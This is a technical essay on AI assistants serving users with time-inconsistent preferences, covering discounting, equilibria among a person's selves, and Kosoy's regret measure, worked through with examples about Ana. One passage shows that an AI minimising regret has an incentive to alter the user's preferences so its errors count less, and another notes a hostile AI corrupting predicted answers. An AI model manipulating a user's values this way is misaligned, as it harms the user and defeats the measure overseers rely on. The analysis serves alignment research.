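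A committed plan also depends on when it was made. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, the planner chooses between a reward of 2 at once and a reward of 3 one step later. If the plan begins when the choice arises, the discounted values are 2 and 1.5, and the planner takes the 2. If it began two steps earlier, the values are 2/3 and 3/4, and the planner waits for the 3. A committed AI must therefore remember its starting date, and the choice of date can be arbitrary. If Ana already has a membership and switches her assistant on in February, the committed plan is to stay at home.

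### Why the ordinary Bellman equation fails

The Bellman equation saves work by letting each earlier step reuse the value of what comes after it. In the gym example, reusing that value gives the wrong answer. If Ana exercises, the value from February onwards is −1. Discounting that by the one-month weight of ½ and subtracting the membership price of 1 gives −1 − ½ = −1.5, but January's self values the plan at +1. A different discount factor wouldn't help, because January's self values the exercise and its benefit together at −8 + 10 = +2, and multiplying −1 by a positive number can't give +2.

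Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, identify the property that is missing. Let $D(s,t)$ be the weight that the self at time $s$ gives to a reward at time $t$. The Bellman equation needs

$$D(s,t) = D(s,u)\,D(u,t)$$

for every time $u$ in between. Ana's weight from January to March is 1/3, but her weight from January to February times her weight from February to March is ½ × ½ = ¼. If the weight must also depend only on the delay, as in Strotz's result, then under mild conditions only exponential discounting remains.

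The Bayesian in Sozou's example does not know how likely a promised reward is to vanish, and she has the property that the Bellman equation requires. In January her weights are also $1/(1+t)$. If the gym is still open in February, she has learned that it is probably safe, and her weight for March is 2/3 rather than ½. Exercising is then worth −16 + 20 = 4 to her in February, so she goes. January's value is therefore −1 + ½ × 4 = +1, the same as the value calculated directly from her January weights.

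### Computing what the selves will do

Backward induction still works if it passes back the later selves' actions and the rewards they lead to, but not the later selves' valuations of those rewards. The last self's choice is easy to find because nothing follows it. The self before her takes that choice as given, weighs all the resulting rewards by her own discount function, and picks her best action. The procedure then repeats for each earlier self.

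Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, turn this idea into a learning method. A subgame perfect equilibrium is one in which every player's action is best in every situation she might face, including situations that never arise. Lesmana and Pun keep the form of the Bellman equation but add a correction. For problems of discounting it comes to

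$$Q_t = r_t + E[Q_{t+1}] - \big(L_{t+1} - L_t\big)$$

where $Q_t$ is the value of an action to the self at time $t$, $r_t$ is its immediate reward, and $L_{t+1}$ and $L_t$ are the expected later rewards as the next self and the present self weigh them. For Ana's full plan this gives −1 + (−1) − (−1 − 2) = +1. The correction simply replaces the next self's valuation with the present self's. The price is extra bookkeeping, since the algorithm has to track how different selves value the same later rewards.

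Finding the equilibrium also requires a new definition of progress. Standard policy iteration improves a policy one action at a time, relying on a theorem that an improvement at one step never makes the policy worse at another. That theorem fails here, since changing February's action from exercising to going home raises February's value from −1 to 0 but lowers the value of buying in January from +1 to −1.

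Lesmana and Pun's algorithm, backward policy iteration, starts with any policy and sweeps from the last period to the first. In each period and state, it computes the value of every action to the self who chooses there, given the later actions it has already revised. It replaces the current action only if another is strictly better. It repeats the sweep until no action changes.

The proof compares two policies at the latest period in which their values differ. One policy is better if its values in that period are at least as high in every state and higher in some. Every sweep that changes the policy makes it better, so the algorithm can never return to an earlier policy, and with finitely many states and actions it must stop. It stops only when no self would prefer a different action, so the final policy is an equilibrium. If the algorithm always picks the best action rather than just a better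 one, a single sweep is enough.

The proofs cover problems with a fixed last period and policies that depend only on the date and the current state. Lesmana and Pun also derive two training algorithms and examine them on the problem of an investor who wants high expected wealth with low variance. Such an investor is also dynamically inconsistent. She may initially plan to take less risk after a gain, to narrow the spread of possible outcomes. After the gain, the outcomes it ruled out no longer add to the variance, so she has less reason to be careful. However, her criterion is fixed and known, so the example doesn't show how well the method would work when a person's preferences first have to be learned.

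Experiments suggest that an agent can perform much worse if it ignores its own time inconsistency. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) compares two agents with the same hyperbolic discounting on 50 Atari games. The agent trained on a time-consistent objective outperformed the time-inconsistent one by a mean of 40 per cent and a median of 18 per cent. A game's score doesn't depend on the player's preferences, so the result concerns effective learning, not which of a person's selves an assistant should serve.

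Ko and Huh avoid recursion on values. Their method assumes a simulator that a computer can differentiate. It first trains a neural network to choose actions by simulating many runs and adjusting the network to raise the total discounted reward. This gives only a rough policy. Then, for a given moment and state, it simulates many runs from that point, discounts them as the self at that moment would, and calculates how much a small increase in each state variable, such as wealth, would add to the total. The average over the runs estimates what the variable is worth to that self. The method then chooses the action that maximises the immediate reward plus, for each variable, this worth times the action's effect on the variable. The rule comes from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition that the best control must satisfy at every moment.

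One of Ko and Huh's tests is a hyperbolic version of the Merton problem, in which an investor repeatedly decides how much to consume and how much to put in risky assets. The table gives the average distance, over ten runs, between each method's policy and an equilibrium that they computed separately.

| Method | Error in consumption | Error in investment |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a common trial-and-error method | 0.47 | 0.54 |
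| Ko and Huh's first stage alone | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Network fitted to the equilibrium equations (PINN) | 0.067 | 0.047 |
| Network fitted to backward integral equations (BSVIE) | 0.064 | 0.041 |
| Ko and Huh's full method | 0.0035 | 0.00000006 |

They describe the improvement as several orders of magnitude. That is true for investment, but for consumption the error is about eighteen times smaller than that of the best competing method. Consumption is probably the better test, because in the standard Merton problem the best investment share doesn't depend on how the investor discounts. The comparison with the first stage alone is fairer than the one with PPO, which had no simulator to differentiate, and it shows that most of the accuracy comes from the second stage.

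The full method still targets the equilibrium among selves, so it changes only how an AI computes that target. It also requires each self's discount function. The field is young even when those functions are known. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on learning such equilibria in continuous time as very limited.

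### One player for each history

In the gym example, Ana's selves disagree about how much March matters, but they agree about what exercise will do. Kosoy's proposal also lets them disagree about the facts. Each history has its own player, so the Ana who has seen a forecast of rain is a different player from the Ana who has seen a forecast of sun. Each player chooses only the AI's next action, so their choices together form a complete policy for the AI. This policy is the outcome of the game, and each player judges it by the reward function and beliefs Ana has after that player's history.

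Kosoy states the payoff in words. One way to write it out is

$$u_h(\pi) = E_{\rho \sim \mu_h}\Big[E_\rho\big[\,U_{h,\rho} \mid h, \pi\,\big]\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is a possible reality, which specifies how the world responds to the AI, how Ana's beliefs develop and what reward function each of her selves has. $\mu_h$ is what Ana believes about these realities after history $h$, and $U_{h,\rho}$ is the reward function of the player at $h$ in reality $\rho$. A policy $\pi$ is an equilibrium if no player could raise her own payoff by changing only the AI's action at her own history.

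Because a reality includes the development of Ana's beliefs, she can have opinions about how good her later opinions will be. Suppose that on Wednesday she gives a sunny forecast a probability of 0.5, and expects that on Thursday her probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. If it is 0.1, Thursday's player will have the assistant buy the museum ticket. On Wednesday the assistant can also buy a voucher for 0.5 that covers the coast or the cinema and rules out the museum. The voucher is worth 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 to Wednesday's player.

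If she thinks that her Thursday belief will come from a reliable preliminary outlook, leaving the choice open is worth 7.2 to her, as before, and the equilibrium policy doesn't buy the voucher. If she thinks that it will only reflect her mood, then by her Wednesday belief, buying a ticket on a gloomy Thursday is worth only 5 and holding off on a cheerful Thursday is worth 7. Leaving the choice open is then worth 6 on average, so the equilibrium policy buys the voucher. The AI's action therefore depends on how much Ana trusts, on Wednesday, the belief she will have on Thursday, as Kosoy intends.

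This protection depends on how well Ana knows herself. If on Wednesday she is sure that her belief won't change without news, she assigns a value of 7 to leaving the choice open, so the AI doesn't buy the voucher. When the gloomy mood comes, the AI buys the museum ticket. Every action was best for the player who chose it, but the result is the same as a naive planner would have got.

Reward functions work similarly. Wednesday's player still counts the coast as 10 when she judges the AI's policy, even if she suspects that by Friday she will rate it at only 3. She may also be unsure what her own reward function is, so the model can distinguish a person who finds out what she likes from one whose likes have changed.

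This generality makes the game harder to compute. With two actions and two observations at each step, there are more than a million histories of ten steps, each with its own player. Lesmana and Pun's algorithm stays manageable because its selves depend only on the date and the current state. To use it on Kosoy's game, a designer would need a short summary of each history that captured everything relevant to Ana's beliefs and preferences. Ana must also have beliefs about what would happen under policies the AI will never follow, because she can't compare her options otherwise.

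### Several equilibria, or none

The same person can have more than one equilibrium. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, the later self can take a reward of 1 now or 2 a step later. She is indifferent, because she values a reward one step away at half its size. The earlier self can take ½ or pass the choice on, and she values the later self's two options at ½ and 2/3 respectively. If the later self would wait for the 2, the earlier self passes the choice on and gets 2/3. If the later self would take the 1, the earlier self gets ½ whatever she does. Both patterns satisfy the definition of an equilibrium, though the first is better for the earlier self. Skalse and Abate get a unique answer by having each self choose at random between equally good actions, but a designer could instead break ties in the earlier self's favour.

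In problems without a last period, equilibria can differ much more. Suppose that a run lowers Ana's utility by 4 today and raises it by 6 tomorrow, and that she has quasi-hyperbolic preferences with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.9$. A single run is worth −4 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 6 = −1.3 to her, so she skips it if she expects never to run again, and never running is one equilibrium. In another, each self runs as long as no earlier self has skipped, and after one skip nobody runs again. Today's self then loses 1.3 on her own run but secures all the later ones, which are worth 6.3 to her, so she runs. Ana can therefore run every day or never with the same preferences, depending on the equilibrium. The second equilibrium requires the selves to remember what earlier selves did, which Kosoy's history-based players can do.

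Skalse and Abate prove that an equilibrium without randomness always exists if the problem must end within a fixed number of steps. Without such a limit, one may not exist. In their example, an agent can stay and take a reward of 1, after which she has a 99 per cent chance of facing the same choice two steps later, or she can leave for a reward of 100 that arrives after 29 steps. Leaving is worth 3.33. If her later selves will always stay, staying is worth 3.01, so she should leave. If her next self will leave, staying is worth about 4.1, so she should stay. No fixed choice is stable, and Skalse and Abate conclude that every equilibrium must involve randomness.

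That conclusion seems to hold only for policies that treat every occasion alike. A policy that leaves on every 34th occasion and stays on the others is an equilibrium. On an occasion for leaving, staying would be worth 3.326 and leaving is worth 3.333, while on all the others staying is worth at least 3.337. But the cycle can start at any of 34 points, so allowing the policy to count occasions results in 34 competing equilibria instead of none.

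A further difficulty is that Strotz's consistent planning may not be well defined when there are infinitely many choices. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) shows this by building on a 1973 example by Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari. Ana's gym deposit is a simple illustration. With a deposit of exactly 1, February's self is indifferent. If she goes home when indifferent, January's self wants a deposit just above 1. A deposit of 1.1 is worth 0.45 to January's self and 1.01 is worth 0.495, but at 1 the value drops to −2. Any deposit above 1 can be improved by moving it closer to 1, so no deposit is best.

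If February's self exercises when indifferent, the problem disappears and the best deposit is 1. With more selves, however, two earlier selves may need the same tie broken in opposite ways. Gul and Pesendorfer propose an approximation that is always well defined and that nobody could distinguish from Strotz's model by observing choices. An AI that deals in whole cents avoids this difficulty, but Kosoy does not prove that her game has an equilibrium in general. Researchers are still studying when equilibria exist. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026), for instance, examines the question for agents that earn a bonus for acting somewhat randomly.

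### When every self would rather be bound

Foresight can help or hurt a present-biased person. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) imagine someone who goes to the cinema every Saturday and must miss one of the next four films to write a report. The films get better each week. Suppose they are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and she values any future film at half its worth ($\beta = 1/2$), with no other discounting. A naive person puts the report off each week because half the value of the next film is less than the value of the present one, and she ends up missing the best film. A sophisticated person sees that if she hasn't written the report by the third Saturday, she will leave it to the fourth. She writes it on the second Saturday, because losing 5 then is better than losing half of 13, or 6.5.

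Now suppose she has a free ticket for just one of the four films. On the third Saturday she would use it, since 8 is more than half of 13. On the second, knowing this, she would use it because 5 is more than half of 8. So on the first she uses it, because 3 is more than half of 5, and sees the worst film. The naive person, who believes that she will wait for the best film, waits until the third Saturday and sees the film worth 8.

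A binding promise to wait for the last film would have been better for every self of the sophisticated person. In equilibrium, the first self uses the ticket and gets 3, which leaves the other three with nothing. The promise would be worth 6.5 to each of the first three selves and 13 to the last. In the gym example, by contrast, commitment helps January's self at the expense of February's.

The bias doesn't have to be large. Suppose there are 25 films, each 10 per cent better than the one before, and $\beta$ is 0.9, close to what Augenblick and his colleagues estimated for work. Waiting one more week is always worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times as much as going now, so a sophisticated person uses her ticket on the first film, although the last is nearly ten times as good. A naive person goes to the 24th and loses about 9 per cent. This agrees with O'Donoghue and Rabin's general finding that when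 rewards are immediate, a small present bias can severely harm only sophisticated people. An AI that took Ana to the first film would have zero regret by Kosoy's measure, because no self could gain by changing only her own action.

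## Measuring an AI's errors by the preferences of each moment

The equilibrium among Ana's selves gives an AI a target. A learning AI will miss it at first, so a designer also needs to measure how far it falls short. For a consistent user, the Bellman errors of single actions add up exactly to the total loss. Kosoy also adds up these errors but has a different self judge each one, so the sum no longer measures the total loss.

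### How single errors add up to a loss

Researchers call the result for consistent users the performance difference lemma. Kakade and Langford proved an early version, which compares any two policies, in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) notes that versions for problems with a fixed last step, such as Ana's weekend, are very common.

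Let $V$ be the value function of the reference policy, $h_t$ the history at step $t$, and $r_t$ the reward the AI then earns. For three steps with nothing after the last,

$$[V(h_0) - r_0 - V(h_1)] + [V(h_1) - r_1 - V(h_2)] + [V(h_2) - r_2] = V(h_0) - (r_0 + r_1 + r_2)$$

Each later value appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so only the first remains. The right-hand side is what the reference policy would earn on average, minus what the AI did earn. On the left, $r_t + V(h_{t+1})$ averages out to $Q(h_t,a_t)$, the value of taking the AI's action $a_t$ and then following the reference policy. Each bracket is therefore, on average, the Bellman error of one action:

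$$V(h_0) - E_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] = E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \big(V(h_t) - Q(h_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

If the user discounts future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the error at step $t$ has the weight $\gamma^t$.

Suppose Ana's assistant correctly waits on Wednesday but then books the cinema whatever the forecast. It earns 4, while the best policy earns 7. Its error on Friday is 10 − 4 = 6 after a forecast of sun and 0 after a forecast of rain, which averages 3, and 7 − 3 = 4. If it buys the museum ticket a quarter of the time and otherwise acts as before, its expected error is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 3 = 2.75. It then earns ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 4 = 4.25, which is again 7 minus the error.

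An action's error includes all the later reward the action forfeits. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), which proves a discounted form of the lemma, gives the example of an agent that earns 1 per round until it makes one wrong move, and 0 in every round after that. With $\gamma = 0.99$, never making the move is worth 100. An agent that makes it in the first round earns only 1, so the error is 99. Every later error is 0 because the agent's actions no longer affect its reward.

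A common alternative divides time into episodes and compares the agent's performance in each episode with the best it could have done from that episode's starting point. With episodes of ten rounds, the agent would have a measured loss of 9 in the first episode and none afterwards. An AI could therefore do permanent damage and still score well.

### What is left when different selves judge

Kosoy defines regret for a changing user as the sum of Bellman errors against the equilibrium value, over the selves that actually occurred. She gives the definition in words. In symbols it becomes

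$$\text{Regret} = \sum_t \big[V_t(h_t) - Q_t(h_t,a_t)\big]$$

where $V_t(h)$ is the value of following the equilibrium policy from history $h$, according to the preferences and beliefs of the self at step $t$. $Q_t(h_t,a_t)$ is the value, to the same self, of taking the AI's action first and then following the equilibrium. No term can be negative, since no self can gain by changing only her own action. An AI that follows the equilibrium has zero regret.

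The values no longer cancel, because the first self's error contains $-V_0(h_1)$ and the second self's contains $+V_1(h_1)$. Kosoy does not derive what remains, but it follows from her definition. Suppose that each self has correct beliefs about what the AI's action will lead to, and values the future as a plain sum of rewards, with any discounting already included in how she scores them. Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$ as the self at that step scores it. Then

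$$E[\text{Regret}] = V_0(h_0) - E\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] + E\Big[\sum_{t\ge1} \big(V_t(h_t) - V_{t-1}(h_t)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is what the first self expected from the equilibrium. The second subtracts the rewards the AI collected, each as scored by the self who received it. The last term adds up the revaluations. Each revaluation is the difference between what the new self and the previous self think the rest of the future is worth at the same moment. Lesmana and Pun subtract this difference in the corrected Bellman equation they use for discounting.

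False beliefs add another term. For each step, it is the true average of $r_t + V_t(h_{t+1})$ minus the average that the self at that step expected. If Ana's selves are too hopeful, this term is negative, and she can end up with much less than she expected even if the AI has no regret.

The revaluations are small if the person changes little. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and only the discount weights change, a revaluation can't exceed the total change in the weights between one self and the next. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use such changes to bound what the first self loses when an agent makes a new plan at every step. Larger changes can seriously affect an agent's behaviour, but Lattimore and Hutter conclude that rounding errors in an exponential discount function can't.

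### Regret in the gym example

In Skalse and Abate's gym example, the equilibrium policy has Ana go home in January, and would also have her go home in February if she had a membership. Suppose the AI instead buys the membership and then makes her exercise. January's self expects the equilibrium policy to be followed after the purchase, so she values buying at −1 and going home at 0, which makes buying an error of 1. February's self values exercising at −1 and going home at 0, so making her exercise is also an error of 1. The total regret is 2, even though January's self values the actual outcome 1 higher than the equilibrium outcome.

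The formula gives the same result. January's self expected 0 from the equilibrium. The selves who received the rewards value them at −1, −16 and 30, which add up to 13. The revaluation in February is 0, because both selves value going home at 0. The revaluation in March is 15, because the benefit of exercise is worth 30 to the self who enjoys it but was worth only 15 a month earlier. The total is 0 − 13 + 15 = 2.

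Now suppose that in January the AI can also lock the plan in, so that nobody can cancel the exercise. January's self values the full plan at +1, so locking it in is her best action and becomes the equilibrium:

| What the AI does | Worth to January's self | Regret without a lock | Regret if a lock is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes home | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Buys, then goes home | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Buys, then exercises | +1 | 2 | 3 |
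| Buys and locks the exercise in | +1 | – | 0 |

The last two rows describe the same three months for Ana. In both, Ana in February would rather have stayed at home. When the plan is locked, she has no action to take, so the sum includes no error for her objection. The measure therefore depends on what the AI can do. If the AI gains a new way to bind her, going home in January changes from the right action to a mistake of size 1.

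An AI with more power over the future therefore gives more weight to the preferences Ana has now and less to those she will have later. She may want this from a savings plan, but it seems much less attractive in an AI that could settle the next thirty years of her life in one afternoon. Kosoy's definition treats the two cases alike unless Ana expects her later judgement to be better.

The measure is useful against procrastination. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can stop at any step and collect a single reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent cares only about rewards at the present step and the next. At every step it plans to stop at the next one, where the reward is larger, so it never stops and gets no reward.

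The loss is only 2/3 by the first self's preferences, because that is the reward she planned to collect, but Kosoy's regret is much larger. In an equilibrium without randomness, the selves alternate between stopping and waiting. A self whose turn it is to stop knows that the next one would wait, so waiting is worth nothing to her and her error is the whole reward she passes up. These errors total about 48 over the first hundred steps, and the total keeps growing.

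This agent has two such equilibria, one in which the odd steps stop and one in which the even steps do, and the regret is nearly the same against both. In other cases, the regret depends heavily on the equilibrium. The present-biased Ana had one equilibrium in which she runs every day and another in which she never runs. An AI that never takes her running has zero regret against the never-running equilibrium. It has a regret of 5 against the other, because skipping the first run spares her 1.3 but loses her later runs worth 6.3. A designer therefore has to specify the equilibrium for the regret to be meaningful.

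### Adding errors needs a common scale

Adding January's 1 to February's 1 assumes that a unit of value means the same to both selves, which their preferences alone don't determine. As Lattimore and Hutter point out, multiplying all of a self's discount weights by the same positive number doesn't change how she ranks policies. But doubling the weights does double her Bellman errors. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that a person is time-consistent exactly when each later self's weights are a positive multiple of the first self's weights for the remaining dates.

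The problem arises even with ordinary exponential discounting. If each self gives the present a weight of 1, the first self's loss is the sum of the errors weighted by $\gamma^t$, as in the lemma, so the unweighted sum overstates that loss. The correct weights are obvious for a consistent user, but not for Ana at the gym. Her January self gives February a weight of ½. Applying that weight to February's error would make the regret 1.5, but it would favour her January self's view of how much February matters.

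An AI that still makes mistakes could exploit the scale by changing a person's preferences so that its mistakes count for less. In the weekend example, suppose that something the assistant does on Wednesday dulls Ana's interest in the coast, so that on a sunny Friday she rates it at 4.1 and the cinema at 4. The equilibrium policy still books the coast, since she slightly prefers it, so Wednesday's self still values the equilibrium at 7 and the action that dulled her interest counts as no error. If the assistant then books the cinema, Friday's self counts an error of only 0.1. The expected regret is 0.05, although Wednesday's self has lost 3.

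An AI that followed the equilibrium perfectly would book the coast and do no harm here. But regret is meant to measure imperfect AIs, and an AI that minimises regret has a reason to make Ana care less about things it does badly. A designer could fix the scale, for instance by always giving the difference between two standard outcomes the same size. That would be a judgement about how to compare selves, which Kosoy's sketch does not include.

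### Paying for swings in belief

The same arithmetic applies when only beliefs change. Suppose Ana must choose between two evening courses, A and B. One will suit her and is worth 1, while the other is worth 0. The assistant has enrolled her in A. Until enrolment closes on Wednesday night, it can switch her to the other course for a fee of 0.05. Her confidence that A is the right course is 0.6 on Monday, 0.3 on Tuesday and 0.6 again on Wednesday, though she learns nothing on any of these days.

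If Ana doesn't foresee these swings, on Tuesday she values switching to B at 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65 and staying in A for good at 0.3, so the assistant switches. On Wednesday she values switching back at 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 and staying in B at 0.4, so it switches again. Ana has lost 0.10 and is back where she started, but the assistant's regret is zero.

Monday's self expected 0.6. If A really has a 0.6 chance of being right, Ana gets 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.5 on average, and the revaluations account for the difference. Tuesday's self values the future at 0.65 and Monday's self values it at 0.6, a revaluation of +0.05. Once Ana is enrolled in B, Wednesday's self values the future at 0.55 and Tuesday's self values it at 0.7, a revaluation of −0.15. The two revaluations add up to −0.10, so the wasted fees aren't counted as the AI's error. If A's real chance is only 0.3, Ana gets 0.2 on average, and the extra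 loss of 0.3 isn't counted either, because it falls under the term for false beliefs.

If Ana foresees the swings, her Tuesday self knows that her Wednesday self will switch back. Switching to B is then worth 0.3 − 0.10 = 0.2 to her Tuesday self and staying in A is worth 0.3, so the equilibrium policy stays in A. An AI that switched would have a regret of 0.10, which is the amount it wasted by switching.

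An AI may also be able to predict a swing in Ana's preferences that she doesn't. In this example, it can act on that prediction by waiting a day. Waiting also has zero regret, because Tuesday's self expects the same switch to be available on Wednesday for the same fee. By Wednesday, Ana wants A again. But if the fee rises to 0.07 on Wednesday, Tuesday's self values waiting at 0.63 and switching at once at 0.65. An AI that waits then has a regret of 0.02, even though waiting saves her at least 0.10, because regret is calculated from what the user believes about herself, even if the AI's predictions are more accurate.

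Foresight doesn't always prevent the waste. Suppose the assistant can make an enrolment final on any day, for another 0.10. Tuesday's self would switch to B and make it final, because 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 is more than the 0.3 she would get by staying in A. Monday's self foresees this and expects only 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 if she does nothing, so she makes A final first and gets 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.5. In equilibrium, Ana gives up 0.10 to guard against a passing doubt, as much as she wasted when she foresaw nothing.

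### Acting now or waiting for a better judgement

Sometimes Ana has good reason to let her later self decide. Suppose the assistant must enrol her irreversibly, either today or tomorrow, and that waiting a day lowers the value of enrolling her by 0.1. She is 0.6 confident in A, so enrolling her in A today is worth 0.6 to her. If the assistant waits, it will follow whatever judgement she makes tomorrow. If she believes today that this judgement has a 90 per cent chance of being right, waiting is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the equilibrium policy is to wait. If she believes the chance is only 50 per cent, waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the equilibrium policy is to enrol her today. The two options are worth the same when she believes the chance is 70 per cent.

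A Bayesian would ignore worthless information and still choose A, so waiting could never be worth less to her than 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Ana can do worse because tomorrow she will act on whatever she believes then, however she came to believe it.

Now suppose Ana is certain she wants A, but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that something will change her preference to B overnight. If that happens, she will ask for B tomorrow, which she values at 0 today. By her current preferences, waiting is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and acting today is worth 1.

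| What Ana believes today | Acting now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 confident in A, and tomorrow's judgement is 90% accurate | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 confident in A, and tomorrow's judgement is 50% accurate | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Certain of A, with a 30% chance of an altered preference | 1 | 0.6 |

Kosoy uses this difference to distinguish legitimate changes in values, which improve a person's beliefs about the reward function she already has, from illegitimate ones, which replace the reward function itself. Kosoy argues that the equilibrium policy has an incentive to encourage legitimate changes and avoid illegitimate ones, as it does in these examples.

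The two cases can look identical on the day, because Ana sincerely says in both that she now wants B. The equilibrium depends on how likely today's self thinks it is that tomorrow's choice will be right by today's reward function. Tomorrow's judgement is good evidence about what she already wants in the first row, but in the third it is evidence only that something has changed her.

Most real changes probably mix the two. Suppose Ana is 0.6 confident in A and thinks that time to reflect would make her judgement 90 per cent accurate, but that an overnight alteration might make her choice random. Waiting is better as long as she puts the chance of alteration below one half, where waiting is worth ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6, the same as choosing now. If the alteration would always lead her to the wrong course, the limit falls to about 22 per cent. A person who is unsure of her values can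 therefore accept a considerable risk of having them changed for a chance to understand them better, though someone who is already certain would gain nothing by taking that risk.

Kosoy applies the same reasoning to an AI that predicts the user's later beliefs instead of waiting for them. If the assistant could predict tomorrow's judgement exactly, it would avoid the delay, and following the prediction would be worth 0.9. Kosoy worries that a hostile AI may control some of the futures the assistant predicts and dictate the user's answer there. A user who knows of this danger will trust the prediction less, and an AI that acts on the user's present beliefs will take that into account. In the example, following the prediction is better than acting on today's belief if Ana thinks the chance of a corrupted answer is below one third.

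As with the voucher for the coast or the cinema, none of this protects Ana from a change she doesn't foresee. If she never considers that her preferences might be altered overnight, she values waiting at 0.9 rather than 0.6. The AI's regret for waiting is then 0.1 rather than 0.4, and it would be zero if she lost nothing by the delay. After the alteration, her new self judges by her new preferences, so the regret for giving her B is zero.

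The boundary between the two kinds of change also depends on how a designer writes the reward function. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, study problems in which a reward depends both on a person's state when she receives it and on her state when she evaluates the plan. Dependence on her state when she receives the reward causes no inconsistency. If Ana enjoys the coast less when she is tired, her plan can include "stay at home if tired". Dependence on her state when she evaluates the plan does cause inconsistency, because each later self evaluates it from a new state. If Ana is tired on Wednesday, she might rate a Saturday trip lower even though she will be rested by then.

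Suppose Ana stops liking the sea. If her reward function on Wednesday gives the coast 10 whether or not she will enjoy it, that function has since changed illegitimately, and Ana on Wednesday has a reason to prevent the change. If it gives a high reward to whatever she will enjoy on the day, it hasn't changed, and her new taste is a fact about Saturday that the assistant should find out. Kosoy's model allows both descriptions, and an AI would have to learn which one fits Ana. Many welcome changes, such as acquiring a taste for opera, are illegitimate under the first description, so Kosoy's labels shouldn't be taken to mean that a change is good or bad for the person.

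### Users for whom nothing new is needed

For some users, the extended regret reduces to the subjective regret of the consistent case. Suppose Ana's reward function is fixed, all her selves use the same scale, and she updates by Bayes' rule on what the AI observes. After a forecast of rain, Friday's self values the rest of the weekend at 4, which is what Wednesday's self thought it would be worth after that forecast. Every revaluation is therefore zero, so the values cancel again.

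Kosoy notes that the same holds for a user who never updates, even though a person who ignores evidence is hardly consistent in the usual sense. This is because the definition conditions the user's current beliefs on the AI's history. Suppose that Ana doesn't look at Friday's forecast and still thinks sun and rain equally likely. She would choose the coast, which has an expected value of 5 under that belief, over the cinema, which is worth 4. But she also believes that the forecast is reliable, and the assistant has seen that it predicts rain. Conditioned on that observation, her beliefs make the cinema the better choice, so booking it has no regret. Conditioning on the forecast again doesn't change the beliefs of a user who has already taken it into account.

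This doesn't cover a user who sees the forecast of rain and insists that sun is still as likely as not. She has stopped believing that the forecast is reliable, and this change of belief brings back the revaluations.

The Bellman error matches subjective regret, so it doesn't depend on luck. If the assistant buys the museum ticket on Wednesday, Ana ends up 5 worse off after a forecast of sun and 1 better off after a forecast of rain. In both cases the Bellman error is 2, the average loss.

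So far the averages have used either Ana's probabilities or the true ones. An AI that is still learning knows neither, so Kosoy gives it a prior over the possible worlds and users, which she calls an "ur-prior". Bayesian regret is the average regret under that prior. The prior determines how much weight each mistake gets in the average, while the size of the mistake still depends on the user's beliefs. For example, the assistant that books the cinema after every forecast has an error of 6 whenever the forecast is sun. If its prior gives that forecast a probability of 0.5, as Ana does, its Bayesian regret is 3. If its prior gives it 0.8, its Bayesian regret is 4.8, though Ana would still calculate 3.

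Kosoy therefore adds a condition for Bayesian users. The two averages agree if the AI's prior assumes that the user's beliefs are calibrated, meaning that things she considers 50 per cent likely happen half the time. Kosoy doesn't require calibration in general. Without this assumption, an AI may expect Ana to be wrong about how often an error will matter, but Ana's beliefs still determine which action is the error.

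An AI can have low average regret over a prior and still seriously fail an unusual user. If it starts with a hundred equally likely hypotheses about its user, an average regret of 0.5 is compatible with a regret of 50 under one hypothesis and none under the others. Kosoy's 2019 theorem bounds the average regret, over a finite number of hypotheses, of an agent that can ask a human adviser to act in its place. The bound for the worst hypothesis is larger by a factor equal to the number of hypotheses. The theorem assumes a fixed reward function, and her proposal for users who change has no comparable proof. If the prior gives no weight to anyone like Ana, a low average does not limit the AI's regret when it serves her.

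## Limiting the harm an AI can do while it misunderstands the user

A regret bound covers a user only if at least one of the AI's hypotheses describes that user accurately, an assumption learning theorists call realizability. The evidence then tends to shift probability towards the accurate hypothesis, so mistakes become rarer. If no hypothesis is accurate, the probability goes to whichever has predicted best so far, which may be badly wrong about something the AI has not yet seen.

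Suppose Ana's assistant considers only two hypotheses about how she values her possessions: by how often she uses them, or by what she could sell them for. She mostly goes by use, but she also treasures some damaged recordings of her grandmother that she never plays. If each of her next twenty everyday choices has a probability of 0.9 under the "use" hypothesis and 0.3 under the "sale" hypothesis, the odds in favour of "use" grow by a factor of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The assistant is now practically certain of the "use" hypothesis, under which the recordings are worthless.

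Realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the AI's hypotheses, is hard to satisfy when the AI is learning about a person. An AI can only compute with fairly simple hypotheses. Two agents that model each other also face a problem, because if Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a rich theory of prediction without realizability, but a much less developed theory for agents that act.

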